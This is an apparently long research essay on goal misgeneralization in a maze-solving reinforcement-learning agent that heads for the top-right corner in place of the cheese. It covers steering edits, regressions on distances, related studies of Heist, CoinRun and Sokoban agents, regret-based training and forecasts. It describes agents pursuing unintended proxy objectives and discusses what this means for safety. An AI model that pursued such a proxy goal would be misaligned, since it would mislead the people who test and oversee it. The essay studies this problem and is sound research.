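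A mouse that goes up less often will end up in the bottom-right more often, whatever it is attracted to, so the improvement doesn't mean that the edit made cheese more attractive.

Betley also zeroed the sixteen channels that seemed most important in the original pair of mazes. The move probabilities changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese and not to the top-right. Betley concludes only that the information is spread over many channels, and qualifies even this because zero is a more unusual value for some channels than for others. Channel 121 is often close to zero anyway, so zeroing it produces a fairly ordinary state, but channel 7 normally ranges from about 20 to 55, so zeroing it gives the later layers input they never otherwise receive.

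### A sum of pushes towards moves

These results suggest another description of the agent, Betley's hypothesis that the network contains many components that respond to different things in the image, each adding support for a particular move when it is active. On this account, the last layers combine these contributions, and the mouse makes the move with the strongest total. The contributions match the route to the cheese in training, but some of them favour the route to the corner off distribution.

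A simplified formula makes the idea concrete:

push(a, s) = Σ vₖ(a) × hₖ(s).

Here hₖ(s) is the sum of channel k's activations for image s, and vₖ(a) is how much each unit of that sum adds to the score for move a. The real layers may not add the signals this simply. Suppose that at some fork channel 121 has a sum of 36 and channel 73 a sum of 8. Each unit of channel 121 adds 0.1 to the score for up, and each unit of channel 73 adds 0.1 to the score for right. Up then scores 3.6 and right 0.8, with no term for the cheese or the corner. If probabilities depend on scores as in the earlier contextual formula, the mouse goes up 94% of the time. If channel 121's sum were zero, it would go right 69% of the time.

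A reader commented that this is basically the shard theory picture of the network. Betley agreed, but had not been thinking of shard theory when writing the post.

These components resemble contextual influences, but they favour a move rather than an outcome. Channel 121 favours going up whether that leads to the cheese or to the corner, so it is neither a cheese shard nor a corner shard. It could combine the pulls towards both. If its sum were the strength of the cheese's pull whenever the cheese is up, plus the strength of the corner's pull whenever the corner is up, the formula above would be the contextual formula with its terms grouped by move.

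A single objective could equally produce this. A network that compared the discounted values of cheese and corner would still have to output a move, and a channel that signals "up is the better choice" is a natural last step. With the cheese in the top-right, such a channel would be high mostly when up led to the cheese, provided the mouse valued cheese enough. With distant cheese, it would often be high when up led to the corner. Betley did not control distance, which would make a mouse with fixed values change its choice.

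The table suggests that the network has mostly settled on a direction by the last convolutional layer. When channels 121 and 73 are both above 30 at the same decision square, the mouse can follow only one of them. But off distribution it fails to follow channel 121 in only 4.9% of the mazes where that channel is high, and channel 73 in only 2%. If the two channels are high about equally often, they can be high together in at most about 7% of the mazes where a given one is high, so strong signals for up and right seldom compete at this layer. Weaker signals might still compete, and Betley's threshold of 30 would hide them. But if most of the weighing between directions happens earlier, the last convolutional layer is a poor place to count the agent's objectives.

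### Other evidence about directions and destinations

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) tested whether the mouse had learned a habit of going up and right, with no destination, using one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. In a maze without cheese, the mouse went up with a probability of over 80%, which fits either a habit or an attraction to the corner. They then gave it a maze where it could go up or step left along the route to the corner, and it went left with a probability of 96%. This is only one maze, but a simple habit of going up would have produced the opposite result, so the direction signals must depend on where the corridors lead.

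Trim and Grayston also considered whether the corner might be a stop on the way to the cheese. They put the mouse in the top-right corner with the cheese in the bottom-left, and the probability of the move towards the cheese was below 10%. In that maze, at least, the mouse did not turn to the cheese once it had reached the corner. They analysed the early layers and the one about halfway through individually, but not the last.

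A layer that contains direction signals may also contain information about destinations. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) reports results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a layer's activations, on a separately trained maze network with a modified architecture. A probe on the last block of convolutional layers was trained on 2,000 mazes with cheese in one particular position and 2,000 without cheese, and it detected the cheese with a perfect score. Since the comparison mazes had no cheese anywhere, the probe may have learned only whether there was cheese, not where it was. A probe also can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the original network has discarded information about the cheese by this stage.

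The two kinds of information coexist in an agent that plays Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects coloured keys in a fixed order before reaching a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes probes for the agent's current target and its next direction. In the last convolutional layer, the probes identified the target with 97.6% accuracy and the direction with 51.7%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Two layers later, accuracy was 76.8% for the target and 67.3% for the direction. That network gradually turns a target into a move, and a search for direction signals alone would have missed the information about the target.

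*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and stores its planned route in groups of channels, one group for each direction of movement. Channel 121 is active only around the mouse, so it doesn't store a route this way, but earlier layers of the maze network could have computed one.

None of these studies traces the cheese signal from the halfway layer to channel 121 in the original network. Doing so could show whether the cheese and the corner contribute to the channel separately, and whether the cheese contributes less when it is farther from the corner in a straight line but the path distances stay the same. Betley found that channel 121 is less likely to be high for the route to the cheese when the cheese is far from the corner, as the behavioural statistics would suggest, but did not separate straight-line distance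 from path distance.

Betley reduces the problem to why these components become active on the way to the top-right at all, and offers a self-described wild guess. Early in training, the mouse may have learned to go to the top-right, which was enough to bring it near the cheese. Further training then taught it to go to the cheese itself, but stopped once the mouse succeeded every time, before fully removing the older goal. Snapshots of the network from different stages of training would test this. If the guess is right, channels like 121 should at first have high activations on the way to the corner, even when the cheese is in the training region, and only later on the way to the cheese.

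## Whether other training and other agents give the same mixture

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns one network, trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. Its mixed behavior could be what training usually produces when it leaves the goal ambiguous, or it could depend on that narrow region or on the limits of a small network. It is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run, since Langosco and colleagues report that their agents misgeneralized consistently across random seeds, and Turner mentions that Ulisse Mini saw similar behavior after retraining networks with the same architecture. Neither source gives figures.

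### From the corner square to a 15×15 region

Langosco and colleagues tested their series of networks in mazes with cheese in random places. The mouse got the cheese more often when the region that had held the cheese in training was larger, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

Mini and colleagues report that the first two networks, at the narrow end of the series, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5, although Turner had seen the second do so on rare occasions. The one-proxy hypothesis describes these two networks fairly well, but the fifth clearly contradicts it.

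The maze's geometry may explain why the change comes between the second network and the third. Suppose corridors run only along every second row and column, as in the small maze described at the start. The only open squares in a 2×2 region are then the corner and the squares next to it. A mouse heading for the corner either steps on the cheese along the way or ends up one square from it, so it never has to turn off early. In a 3×3 region, a fork can have the cheese two squares below it and the corner two squares to its right, so this is the smallest region in which training can reward the mouse for turning away from the corner.

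The widest region, 15×15, covers the whole of any maze up to that size and 36% of the squares in a 25×25 maze. Turner says that even the network trained with this region sometimes went to the top-right corner. He later described the evidence as a few videos in which the mouse didn't go to the cheese, and said he thought it had gone up and right but couldn't remember exactly. The evidence that the mouse missed the cheese is therefore stronger than the evidence that it went to the corner. These failures are probably uncommon. A reader guessed that this network would get the cheese more than 95% of the time, and Turner replied with the curve from the original study and called the guess a nice prediction.

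The series therefore runs from networks that ignore distant cheese, through those that show the mixture, to one that nearly always gets the cheese. We can't infer from the rising curve how many objectives any of them has. A mouse with fixed values would also get the cheese more often if wider training had set the value of cheese higher. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know which distances predict each network's choices.

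### Thirteen networks and three distances

Mini and colleagues repeated their three-feature regression on the third to fifteenth networks, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the first two because those networks did not pursue distant cheese, which is the behavior the regression is about.

| Training region | Path distance, decision square to cheese | Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | Straight-line distance, cheese to corner |
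|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
| 4×4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5×5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 6×6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7×7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8×8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
| 9×9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10×10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
| 11×11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12×12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13×13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
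| 14×14 | −0.743 | 0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15×15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the path distance from the decision square to the cheese both have negative coefficients in all thirteen networks, so neither influence is specific to the fifth network. A mouse with simple fixed values would ignore the straight-line distance, so the statistical case against the hypothesis that the mouse has such values extends to all thirteen networks. The earlier reservations about maze size and the shape of the regression apply there too.

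The coefficients in the last column do not shrink towards zero as the region grows, as one might expect if wider training taught the mouse to value cheese further from the corner. They average about −1.59 for the third to eighth networks and −1.77 for the rest. But the same test mazes were closer to some networks' training than to others'. The researchers excluded only mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5, so many of the mazes they kept resembled the fifteenth network's training. If that network succeeded in almost all of those and failed mainly when the cheese was further out, distance from the corner would predict its failures well, however strongly it was drawn to cheese overall.

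The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, by contrast, is zero in three of the thirteen networks, positive in one, and tiny in several others. It is largest in the fifth network, on which the team based its claim that visual closeness to the cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it.

The fifth network also shows roughly how noisy these numbers are, because the team had already run the same regression on 5,239 of its mazes. The coefficients for path distance and straight-line distance were −0.577 and −0.516 in that larger sample, and are −0.348 and −0.745 with about 550 mazes. The sum is −1.093 both times, but the smaller sample shifts 0.229 from path distance to straight-line distance, as one would expect from two features that overlap so heavily. In eight of the thirteen networks, the straight-line coefficient is smaller in magnitude than that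 shift.

A zero coefficient doesn't prove that straight-line distance has no influence, since the penalty on coefficients tends to drop one of two overlapping features. Nine of the ten non-zero coefficients are negative, which would be unlikely if their signs were random, so there may be a weak effect. Mini and colleagues call their findings mostly consistent across the networks, which is fair for the other two distances but generous for straight-line distance. There is little support for the general claim that visual closeness to the cheese influences agents trained in this way.

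### The bet on a stronger agent

A reader commenting on Grietzer's analysis objected that the network was too weak to support many conclusions about more capable agents. A larger network with a different architecture and enough training might learn an explicit route-finding algorithm such as Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest path from a starting point to every other square. The reader expected such an agent to get the cheese more often, perhaps after a sudden jump in performance. The reader also expected that, as agents improved, describing them as cheese-finders would become simpler and more accurate than describing them in terms of shards.

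Turner answered that the network was already strong for its task. It gets the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so does a version that Langosco and colleagues also trained, with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Turner concluded that the full network is at least four times larger than it needs to be. The margin is probably wider when measured in parameters, because a convolutional layer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so cutting both to a quarter leaves about a sixteenth.

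This is a good answer to the objection that the network was too small to learn the training task. It doesn't show that a larger network would generalize in the same way, because policies that succeed in training can behave differently off distribution. Another reader was more suspicious of the task's simplicity than of the network's size, and thought that people should be cautious about drawing lessons from small networks on simple tasks either way.

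To make the disagreement concrete, the first reader proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a recurrent network to learn a model of its environment. It chooses actions from that model's internal state, without running a tree search. The reader gave even odds that it would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and a one-in-five chance that it would do so in more than 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%.

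Turner and the reader agreed more than their argument suggests. The reader thought a nearly perfect cheese-finder was unlikely, and both expected a version of the cheese vector to work on the new agent. They differed mainly on how often the agent would fail, and on whether the distances that predict failure in the original network would still do so. The exchange ends without a result to test their predictions. Turner added that the outcome would matter little for language models, which he thought had improved mostly through more data and parameters, not more elaborate reinforcement learning.

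The reader also objected that slightly broader training would remove the mixture, predicting that if some training mazes had cheese in the bottom-right as well, the mouse would nearly always find the cheese in new mazes. Turner disagreed that slight changes would be enough and cited the 15×15 network. If the mouse trained on both corners did miss the cheese, he leaned towards expecting it to end up far to the right, either high or low, as if it had learned to go right. But he thought another of the reader's proposals, keeping 25 possible cheese positions but scattering them across the maze, had a good chance of producing a mouse drawn to cheese everywhere.

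### How many counterexamples training needs

Experiments in other environments bear on this second objection. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, the agent dodges enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and these agents generally ran past the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made them much less likely to do so. This supports the reader's objection, since a small change to training had a large effect.

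Agents that never saw a misplaced coin in training missed it less often in tests than Langosco and colleagues estimated they would if it were invisible. The agents had apparently kept a weak attraction to coins alongside a much stronger tendency to go right, even though training never required them to distinguish getting the coin from going right.

Across 950 images, the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, though the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. An agent whose policy and critic shared one coherent objective would have stopped or turned back. This shows that one training run can leave different proxies in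 different parts of a system. It doesn't show that the policy itself has several objectives, because the critic doesn't choose moves.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples over a much wider range. In one of their environments, Cheese in the Corner, a mouse navigates a 13×13 maze with the cheese usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, on mazes drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the mouse failed to generalize as intended until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. At 1%, it still behaved as if it were pursuing the corner.

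The input format makes this result more informative. The original mouse had to pick out the cheese as a speck in a colour image, which could easily explain why it relied on location. Here the network receives separate grids of ones and zeros for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so the cheese is as easy to pick out as the mouse, but the network still relied on location.

Fewer counterexamples may be enough when the proxy is an object. In a companion environment, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and a misgeneralizing mouse goes to the dish even when the cheese is elsewhere. Separating the cheese from the dish in 1% of training mazes was enough for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese. So the reader was right that broader training can produce a cheese-finder, but whether a slight change is enough depends on the proxy. Scattering the cheese over 25 squares would be a drastic change by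 comparison, because the cheese would then be away from the corner in most training mazes.

The behavior in one of these experiments looks especially like the original mouse's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran trained agents on 122 mazes that had identical walls and the same starting square and differed only in where the cheese was. The agent got the cheese in a greater proportion of positions as the share of counterexamples grew or the training method improved. Some agents misgeneralized almost everywhere and some not at all, while those in between got the cheese in some positions but not in others.

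Because the walls never change, differences in maze size or the number of dead ends can't produce this pattern, which removes a doubt about the statistics for the original network. However, the published maps show only one training run for each setting, and moving the cheese changes its path distance and straight-line distance together. The maps are good evidence that partial misgeneralization occurs in a second maze environment, but they can't by themselves show whether fixed values or contextual influences produce it.

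### Choosing the mazes where the agent loses most

Counterexamples are useful only if training includes them, and a designer who doesn't know the proxy won't know which ones to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing the proxy. It uses regret, the difference between what the best possible policy would earn in a maze and what the current policy earns. If the best possible policy would earn 0.95 in some maze and a mouse that runs to the corner earns nothing, the mouse's regret is 0.95. A second part of the training procedure, called the adversary, looks for mazes with high regret and trains the agent on them.

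The idealized version of this method minimizes the agent's regret on whichever distribution of mazes is worst for it. Since the network sees the entire maze, a single policy could be optimal in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training stops within ε of that minimum, the agent's average regret is at most ε on every distribution over the same space of mazes, including one in which the cheese is never in the corner. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, as their theorem about rare distinguishing mazes showed.

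Practical methods only approximate this. One method stores mazes on which the agent seems to have high regret and replays them. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also randomly edits the stored mazes to make similar new ones. Both need an estimate of the best possible reward in a maze, usually the highest the agent has ever earned there. The researchers also tried calculating the best possible reward exactly, which is possible here because an ordinary graph algorithm can solve these small mazes.

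In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse to generalize correctly when 1% of mazes were counterexamples, a share at which ordinary training had failed. ACCEL with the exact calculation succeeded in all three environments at every non-zero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. In most cases, the adversary selected counterexamples far more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution.

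The weaker methods still misgeneralized when counterexamples were very rare. In the most complex environment, where the agent collects keys to open chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely finds a high reward by chance in that environment's distinguishing mazes, so the method underestimates how much better the agent could have done. If the training distribution contains no counterexamples, the adversary has none to replay, although ACCEL could still succeed when its edits could create them.

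These results suggest that the mixture is not inevitable. It depends heavily on whether training includes mazes where following the proxy reduces reward. But an agent that goes to the cheese in every test maze might have cheese as its only objective, or it might still have an attraction to the corner that is always too weak to change its path. The reader who bet on DreamerV3 asked what would happen if one subtracted the cheese vector from a perfect cheese-finder, which would be a useful test. If the mouse then travelled purposefully to the corner instead of wandering aimlessly, that would be a sign of a second attraction.

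### A Sokoban agent that plans

Turner answered the reader partly by expressing his doubt, described earlier, that deep convolutional networks can easily represent search. The best evidence on whether such search can emerge comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one bad push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that learned the game without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

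They counted the agent as planning only if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result. They first trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the 8×8 board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. A probe that used only the 32 activations at the square itself did far better than one that used the network's raw input for that square, which is symbolic rather than an image. The network therefore contained information about its own future moves that could not simply be read from the input.

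Across the whole board, the decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the network develop several paths at once, extending some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one example, it began with a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers compare the process to a parallel bidirectional search. They also steered the agent by altering the plans inside the network, which is evidence that it uses them.

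The Sokoban network is also convolutional, so convolution alone doesn't rule out search. But the Sokoban network is recurrent too. Its three main layers run three times before each move, and their state carries over to the next move, so it can extend and revise a plan gradually. The maze network passes each image through its layers once and carries nothing over. Turner had said that learned search was basically ruled out unless one changed the architecture quite a bit, and recurrence is such a change. The result supports the reader's view that some trained networks will search, without contradicting Turner's doubt about the maze network.

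The Sokoban agent's planning does not show that it has a single objective. The definition of planning used for that agent requires only that predicted consequences guide its choices, whereas a mesa-optimizer selects among plans by one explicit criterion. If stronger agents do plan, they may reach the wrong place more efficiently.

### One set of channels for several targets

The key-collecting agent in Heist is a closer test of how a network handles several targets. In normal play, locked doors force it to take the blue key, then the green, then the red, and finally the gem. Researchers built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one item in each arm, so the agent could go straight to any of them. It took the blue key first 93% of the time.

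This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the cheese mazes. Training always rewarded the order, whether the agent had learned that keys open doors or only to pursue blue keys first. But a fixed ranking with blue at the top describes 93% of the choices, whereas the mouse's choice between cheese and corner varies considerably with their positions. So several possible targets in one environment don't necessarily produce a mixture as variable as the mouse's.

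The network also seemed to represent the four items differently from how the mouse's network represented cheese. The researchers ran the agent along a corridor, changing only the item at the end. In the layers they compared, they found no dedicated blue-key channels comparable to the mouse's cheese-tracking channels. The same channels responded to all four items. Their average activations differed in overall level from item to item but rose and fell together along the route, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96.

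The researchers then added the same number to every activation in a layer. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent go to the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key first 52% of the time, though it could still navigate. Their explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the areas the agent has yet to visit, and that these activations rise towards zero as it collects the items. Raising all the activations would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the green key is next.

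A more selective edit supports this. The researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, leaving the corridors open, and the agent went to the fourth arm every time. It still avoided the edited arms when they shuffled the items. So the activations seem to mark places worth visiting more than particular kinds of item.

The stage of the game determines which item attracts the agent, which could be called a contextual influence in a literal sense, but an agent with the single objective of finishing the sequence would also have to track the stage. The result is more useful as a further reason not to infer the number of objectives from the number of channels, since the mouse has many channels for one target and the Heist agent has one set of channels for four targets.

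The Heist findings come from one game, a network with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, and mostly a single snapshot of its training. Adding a constant to a whole layer also produces activations that may never occur in normal play. The researchers couldn't predict which value would lead to which item. Lowering the activations in the last layer favours the red key, and they have no firm explanation for why. In an earlier layer, the agent went to the red key after a small increase instead.

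Langosco and colleagues had earlier adapted the same game so that the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. A single objective of collecting keys, with occasional visits to chests, would explain most of this.

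Another habit is harder to explain with a single objective. The game displays the keys the agent already holds in the top-right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. An agent that wanted to own more keys would gain nothing from keys it already had. An attraction triggered by the sight of a key would produce this behavior, but so would a single objective combined with a failure to tell the displayed keys from keys in the maze.

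## How the choice of description changes predictions for unfamiliar mazes

A useful description of the mouse should predict what it will do in a new maze. A pure cheese-seeker or a pure corner-seeker has only one destination. A mouse with fixed values is drawn to both the cheese and the corner, and discounts each by its path distance. A mouse with contextual influences is also drawn to both, but how strongly it is drawn to each depends on the maze. The table compares the predictions of these descriptions for three kinds of maze unlike those in training.

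| Maze | Pure cheese-seeker | Pure corner-seeker | Fixed values | Contextual influences | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese near the start, corner far away | Cheese | Corner | Cheese, unless the corner is worth much more | Depends on how much each distance matters | Ignored the cheese in one hand-picked maze |
| Cheese close in a straight line but far by path | Cheese | Corner | Corner, if the path to the cheese is long enough | Cheese more often than path distance alone would suggest | Turned to the cheese much less after researchers lengthened the path |
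| No cheese | No destination | Corner | Corner | Corner | Heads towards the top-right |

### Where the predictions come apart

The mouse's refusal of cheese two steps from its start is evidence against fixed values, but how strong that evidence is depends on how steeply the mouse discounts later rewards. Suppose the corner is fifty steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the mouse would refuse the cheese only if it valued the corner about 157 times as much. With a factor of 0.99, about 1.6 times as much would be enough.

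The contextual description makes no firm prediction for this maze until someone measures the weights. Cheese near the start is close to the mouse, which should strengthen its pull, but far from the corner, which should weaken it. Grietzer's three-feature regression can be used to estimate the mouse's chance of getting the cheese if he standardized the distances, as he probably did. For cheese that is one standard deviation closer to the decision square than average, by both measures, the chance is 74% if the cheese is also one standard deviation further from the corner than average. It falls to 41% at two standard deviations and 15% at three. The prediction therefore depends on the size of the maze, since cheese near the start of a small maze is never very far from the corner.

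The regression has more trouble predicting what the mouse will do when the cheese is behind a wall and can only be reached by a long corridor. If the path is one standard deviation longer than average and the straight-line distance is one standard deviation shorter, the two effects nearly cancel, and the mouse has a 78% chance of reaching the cheese, about the same as in an average maze. But the evidence for the straight-line effect is weak, and if path distance accounts for both coefficients, the chance is only 57%.

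Testing on random mazes is unlikely to show which figure is right. Path length and straight-line distance have a correlation of 0.886, so if they followed a bell curve, fewer than one maze in a million would combine a path at least that long with a straight line at least that short. Grietzer's 5,239 mazes would then probably include none. Two versions of the regression can therefore be almost equally accurate on ordinary mazes and differ by twenty percentage points on an unusual one.

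A maze without cheese mainly tests the pure cheese-seeking description, which gives the mouse nowhere to go. The mouse still travels towards the top-right, and Mini and colleagues found that the squares it is most likely to reach lie near the route from the bottom-left to the top-right. It doesn't seem to go there to look for cheese, because the image shows the whole maze, and when Trim and Grayston put the mouse in the top-right corner with cheese in the opposite one, it did not go back for the cheese. The other three descriptions all predict a trip to the top-right corner, so this maze doesn't help choose between them.

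An elaborate utility function could match the contextual predictions in all three mazes, provided it gave cheese a suitable value in each position.

### Scoring the descriptions

The 5,239 mazes with a decision square and cheese outside the training region allow a rough comparison of predictions. Predicting that the mouse always gets the cheese, as a pure cheese-seeker would, is right in 71.4% of them. The three-feature regression is right in 82.4%, which removes about 38% of the errors that "always cheese" makes. In their first write-up, Mini and colleagues used four features on another set of mazes and raised accuracy from 69.1% to 83.3%, removing 46% of the errors.

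Contextual influences should not get credit for the whole improvement, because one of the three features is the path distance to the cheese, which a mouse with fixed values would also take into account. That distance alone gives 75.4%, and the fixed-values description could score higher if it also included the path distance to the corner, as it should. The extra feature in the first write-up, the distance from the decision square to the top-right region, may also have helped because it captures something a mouse with fixed values would use. The contextual description predicts better than "always cheese", but neither of the team's analyses scores the strongest alternatives, simple or elaborate utility models, on the same held-out mazes.

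The best possible score is also unknown, because the mouse draws its moves at random and the researchers recorded only one run in each maze. If the mouse gets the cheese in a particular maze with probability p, even someone who knew the network perfectly would predict the likelier outcome and be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

If the mouse were certain to get the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes and certain to miss it in the rest, a perfect predictor would score 100%, and the regression's 82.4% would leave a good deal unexplained. If the mouse instead had an 85% chance of getting the cheese in four-fifths of the mazes and a 17% chance in the remaining fifth, it would still get the cheese 71.4% of the time overall. A perfect predictor would then score only 84.6%, and the regression would be close to that maximum.

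The true limit probably lies between these extremes. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, the median probability of the move towards the cheese was 0.81, so chance affects the mouse's first step, though later moves may undo a wrong turn. Researchers could calculate the limit without more runs, because the network has no memory and its move probabilities on each square determine how likely the mouse is to reach the cheese within a given number of steps.

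Those probabilities would also be a better target for prediction than the outcome of a single run. When scored by accuracy, predictions of 51% and 99% are equally good if the mouse gets the cheese. Comparing predicted with actual probabilities would show which description is better in the many mazes where the same outcome is more likely under both.

### Measures of goal-directedness

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers some ideas for a fairer test. It compares an agent's performance on a task with what the agent could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it uses its capabilities fully. An agent can score 1 without solving the task perfectly. In the paper's block-stacking tasks, a model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still be highly goal-directed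 if it fully uses the skill it has.

This approach would separate cheese the mouse doesn't pursue from cheese it pursues but fails to reach. Mazes with cheese on the way to the corner could provide the baseline, since the mouse has to walk there but has no competing destination. If it reached cheese twenty steps away in 95% of those mazes, but in only 60% of mazes where it had to turn off the route, poor navigation could explain little of the difference. The score still wouldn't show whether the mouse had fixed values or contextual influences, because both can make it pass up cheese it could easily reach.

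*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to addressing the maze question. It tests whether an agent behaves the same way when the layout of a grid changes but the difficulty of the task does not. It also tests the agent on grids with several goals and uses probes to look for goal-relevant information in the agent's activations.

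The probes are of limited use here, since a mouse of either kind needs to know where the cheese is. The altered layouts are more promising. If someone moves the walls so that the straight-line distances change but the path distances don't, the maze is just as difficult for a mouse with fixed values, which should turn towards the cheese with the same probability as before. Grietzer's hand edits followed this idea informally. A few hundred pairs of mazes, generated by a program rather than picked by a researcher, would be a much more severe test of fixed values than another regression.

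*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions behind behavioural tests and behind searches for goals inside a model, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If that is right, there may be no fact about how many goals the mouse has. Researchers can still test which description predicts the mouse's behaviour better, once they have fixed the mazes, the score and the number of adjustable parameters.

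### Forecasts made before the results

Turner, posting as TurnTrout in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), described the network and its training and asked readers to write down probabilities before they saw any findings. He promised to publish the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches.

One group of questions was about whether the agent had a single mesa-objective that it plans over "in some reasonable sense", several contextually activated goals, or something weirder. Other questions were about whether the team would conclude that the policy combined a cheese-seeking part with a corner-seeking part, and whether researchers could change the mouse's aims without affecting its general ability to solve mazes. Five readers answered most of these questions.

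| Forecaster | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder | Team concludes there are two parts | Aims separable from skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 25% |
| B | 0.5% | Depends on definition | 99% | No estimate | 12% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| E | 80% | 15% | 5% | 85% | 80% |

In the first write-up, Mini and colleagues inferred that the network had not learned a single misgeneralizing goal, and remarked that recent forecasters had expected this. Four of the five had, but only forecaster C thought several contextual goals were the most likely answer, and three favoured something weirder. The forecasts therefore don't show widespread confidence in shard theory.

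They are also a small and imperfect sample. Forecaster A had already talked to the team about its results. Forecaster E mentions recent work on the Heist network, so that answer may have been written after the maze results appeared. E gave 80% to a single objective and 85% to the team finding two parts, which implies at least 65% for both together, so E evidently didn't regard the two descriptions as incompatible.

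The question about two parts asks what the team will conclude, so the team's own opinion settles it, and forecaster B replied in effect that the team could conclude what it liked. The question about a single objective doesn't specify any observation that would count for or against one. Another reader suggested that forecasters should say what they expect if a given assumption holds and if it fails. Otherwise, a forecaster who is wrong can explain the error away and keep their preferred assumptions. That advice fits the maze debate because nobody can make predictions from "a single objective" without specifying which objective.

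Questions about measurable behaviour are easier to score. TurnTrout asked whether an edit could reduce the mouse's success at getting cheese by various amounts while reducing its success at reaching the corner by no more than a quarter. For a 90% reduction, forecasters B, D and E gave probabilities of 70%, 66% and 50%, and the other two gave no figure. Subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of the move towards the cheese by 96% and made moves towards the corner more likely. This result covers first moves rather than how often the mouse gets the cheese, but by this measure the edit meets the 90% threshold and misses the 99% threshold.

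Forecaster D also predicted which distances would matter after controlling for the others. D was most confident, at 92%, that a shorter path from the cheese to the corner would help the mouse get the cheese, but the regressions that control for other distances show the opposite sign. D gave only a 40% chance that the mouse would take the cheese more often when the decision square was closer to the top-right region, and the regressions support D's doubt.

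Grietzer found that the effect of distance from the cheese was fairly smooth, with no sharp threshold. Several readers had expected an abrupt change. Forecaster A suggested that the mouse might go to cheese within about five squares and ignore it beyond that, and another reader predicted a sudden switch from cheese-seeking to corner-seeking as mazes grew. A smooth decline fits graded influences, but a mouse with fixed values and a sharp threshold would also show one if some of its moves were random.

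Before the project began, Turner proposed testing a prediction of shard theory, that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after controlling for path distance. Mini and colleagues say they had privately made the same prediction, and that ordinary reasoning about discounted reward would not lead to it. The regressions supported the prediction only weakly.

One of the questions still open when the first write-up appeared was how often the policy's most probable move leads to the square with the highest critic value. Forecaster B gave a 65% probability that this happens at least 95% of the time at decision squares, and forecaster C gave 15%. The team said it hoped to release work on this later.

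### The safety argument, premise by premise

The number of objectives matters for safety because it affects what people can infer from tests. If an agent has one fixed objective, a researcher who identifies it can predict the agent's choices in untested situations. But if that objective is the wrong one, the agent will pursue it everywhere, with all its skill. Among the maze networks, the one trained with cheese only in the corner square comes closest to having a single fixed objective.

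A researcher can't predict an agent's behaviour from its objective alone. For a mouse with fixed values, the researcher also needs to know the discount factor, and the example of cheese near the start shows how much that can matter. The researcher also needs to know what the mouse is able to do. If it wants to reach the corner but can't find the way, its objective doesn't show where it will end up.

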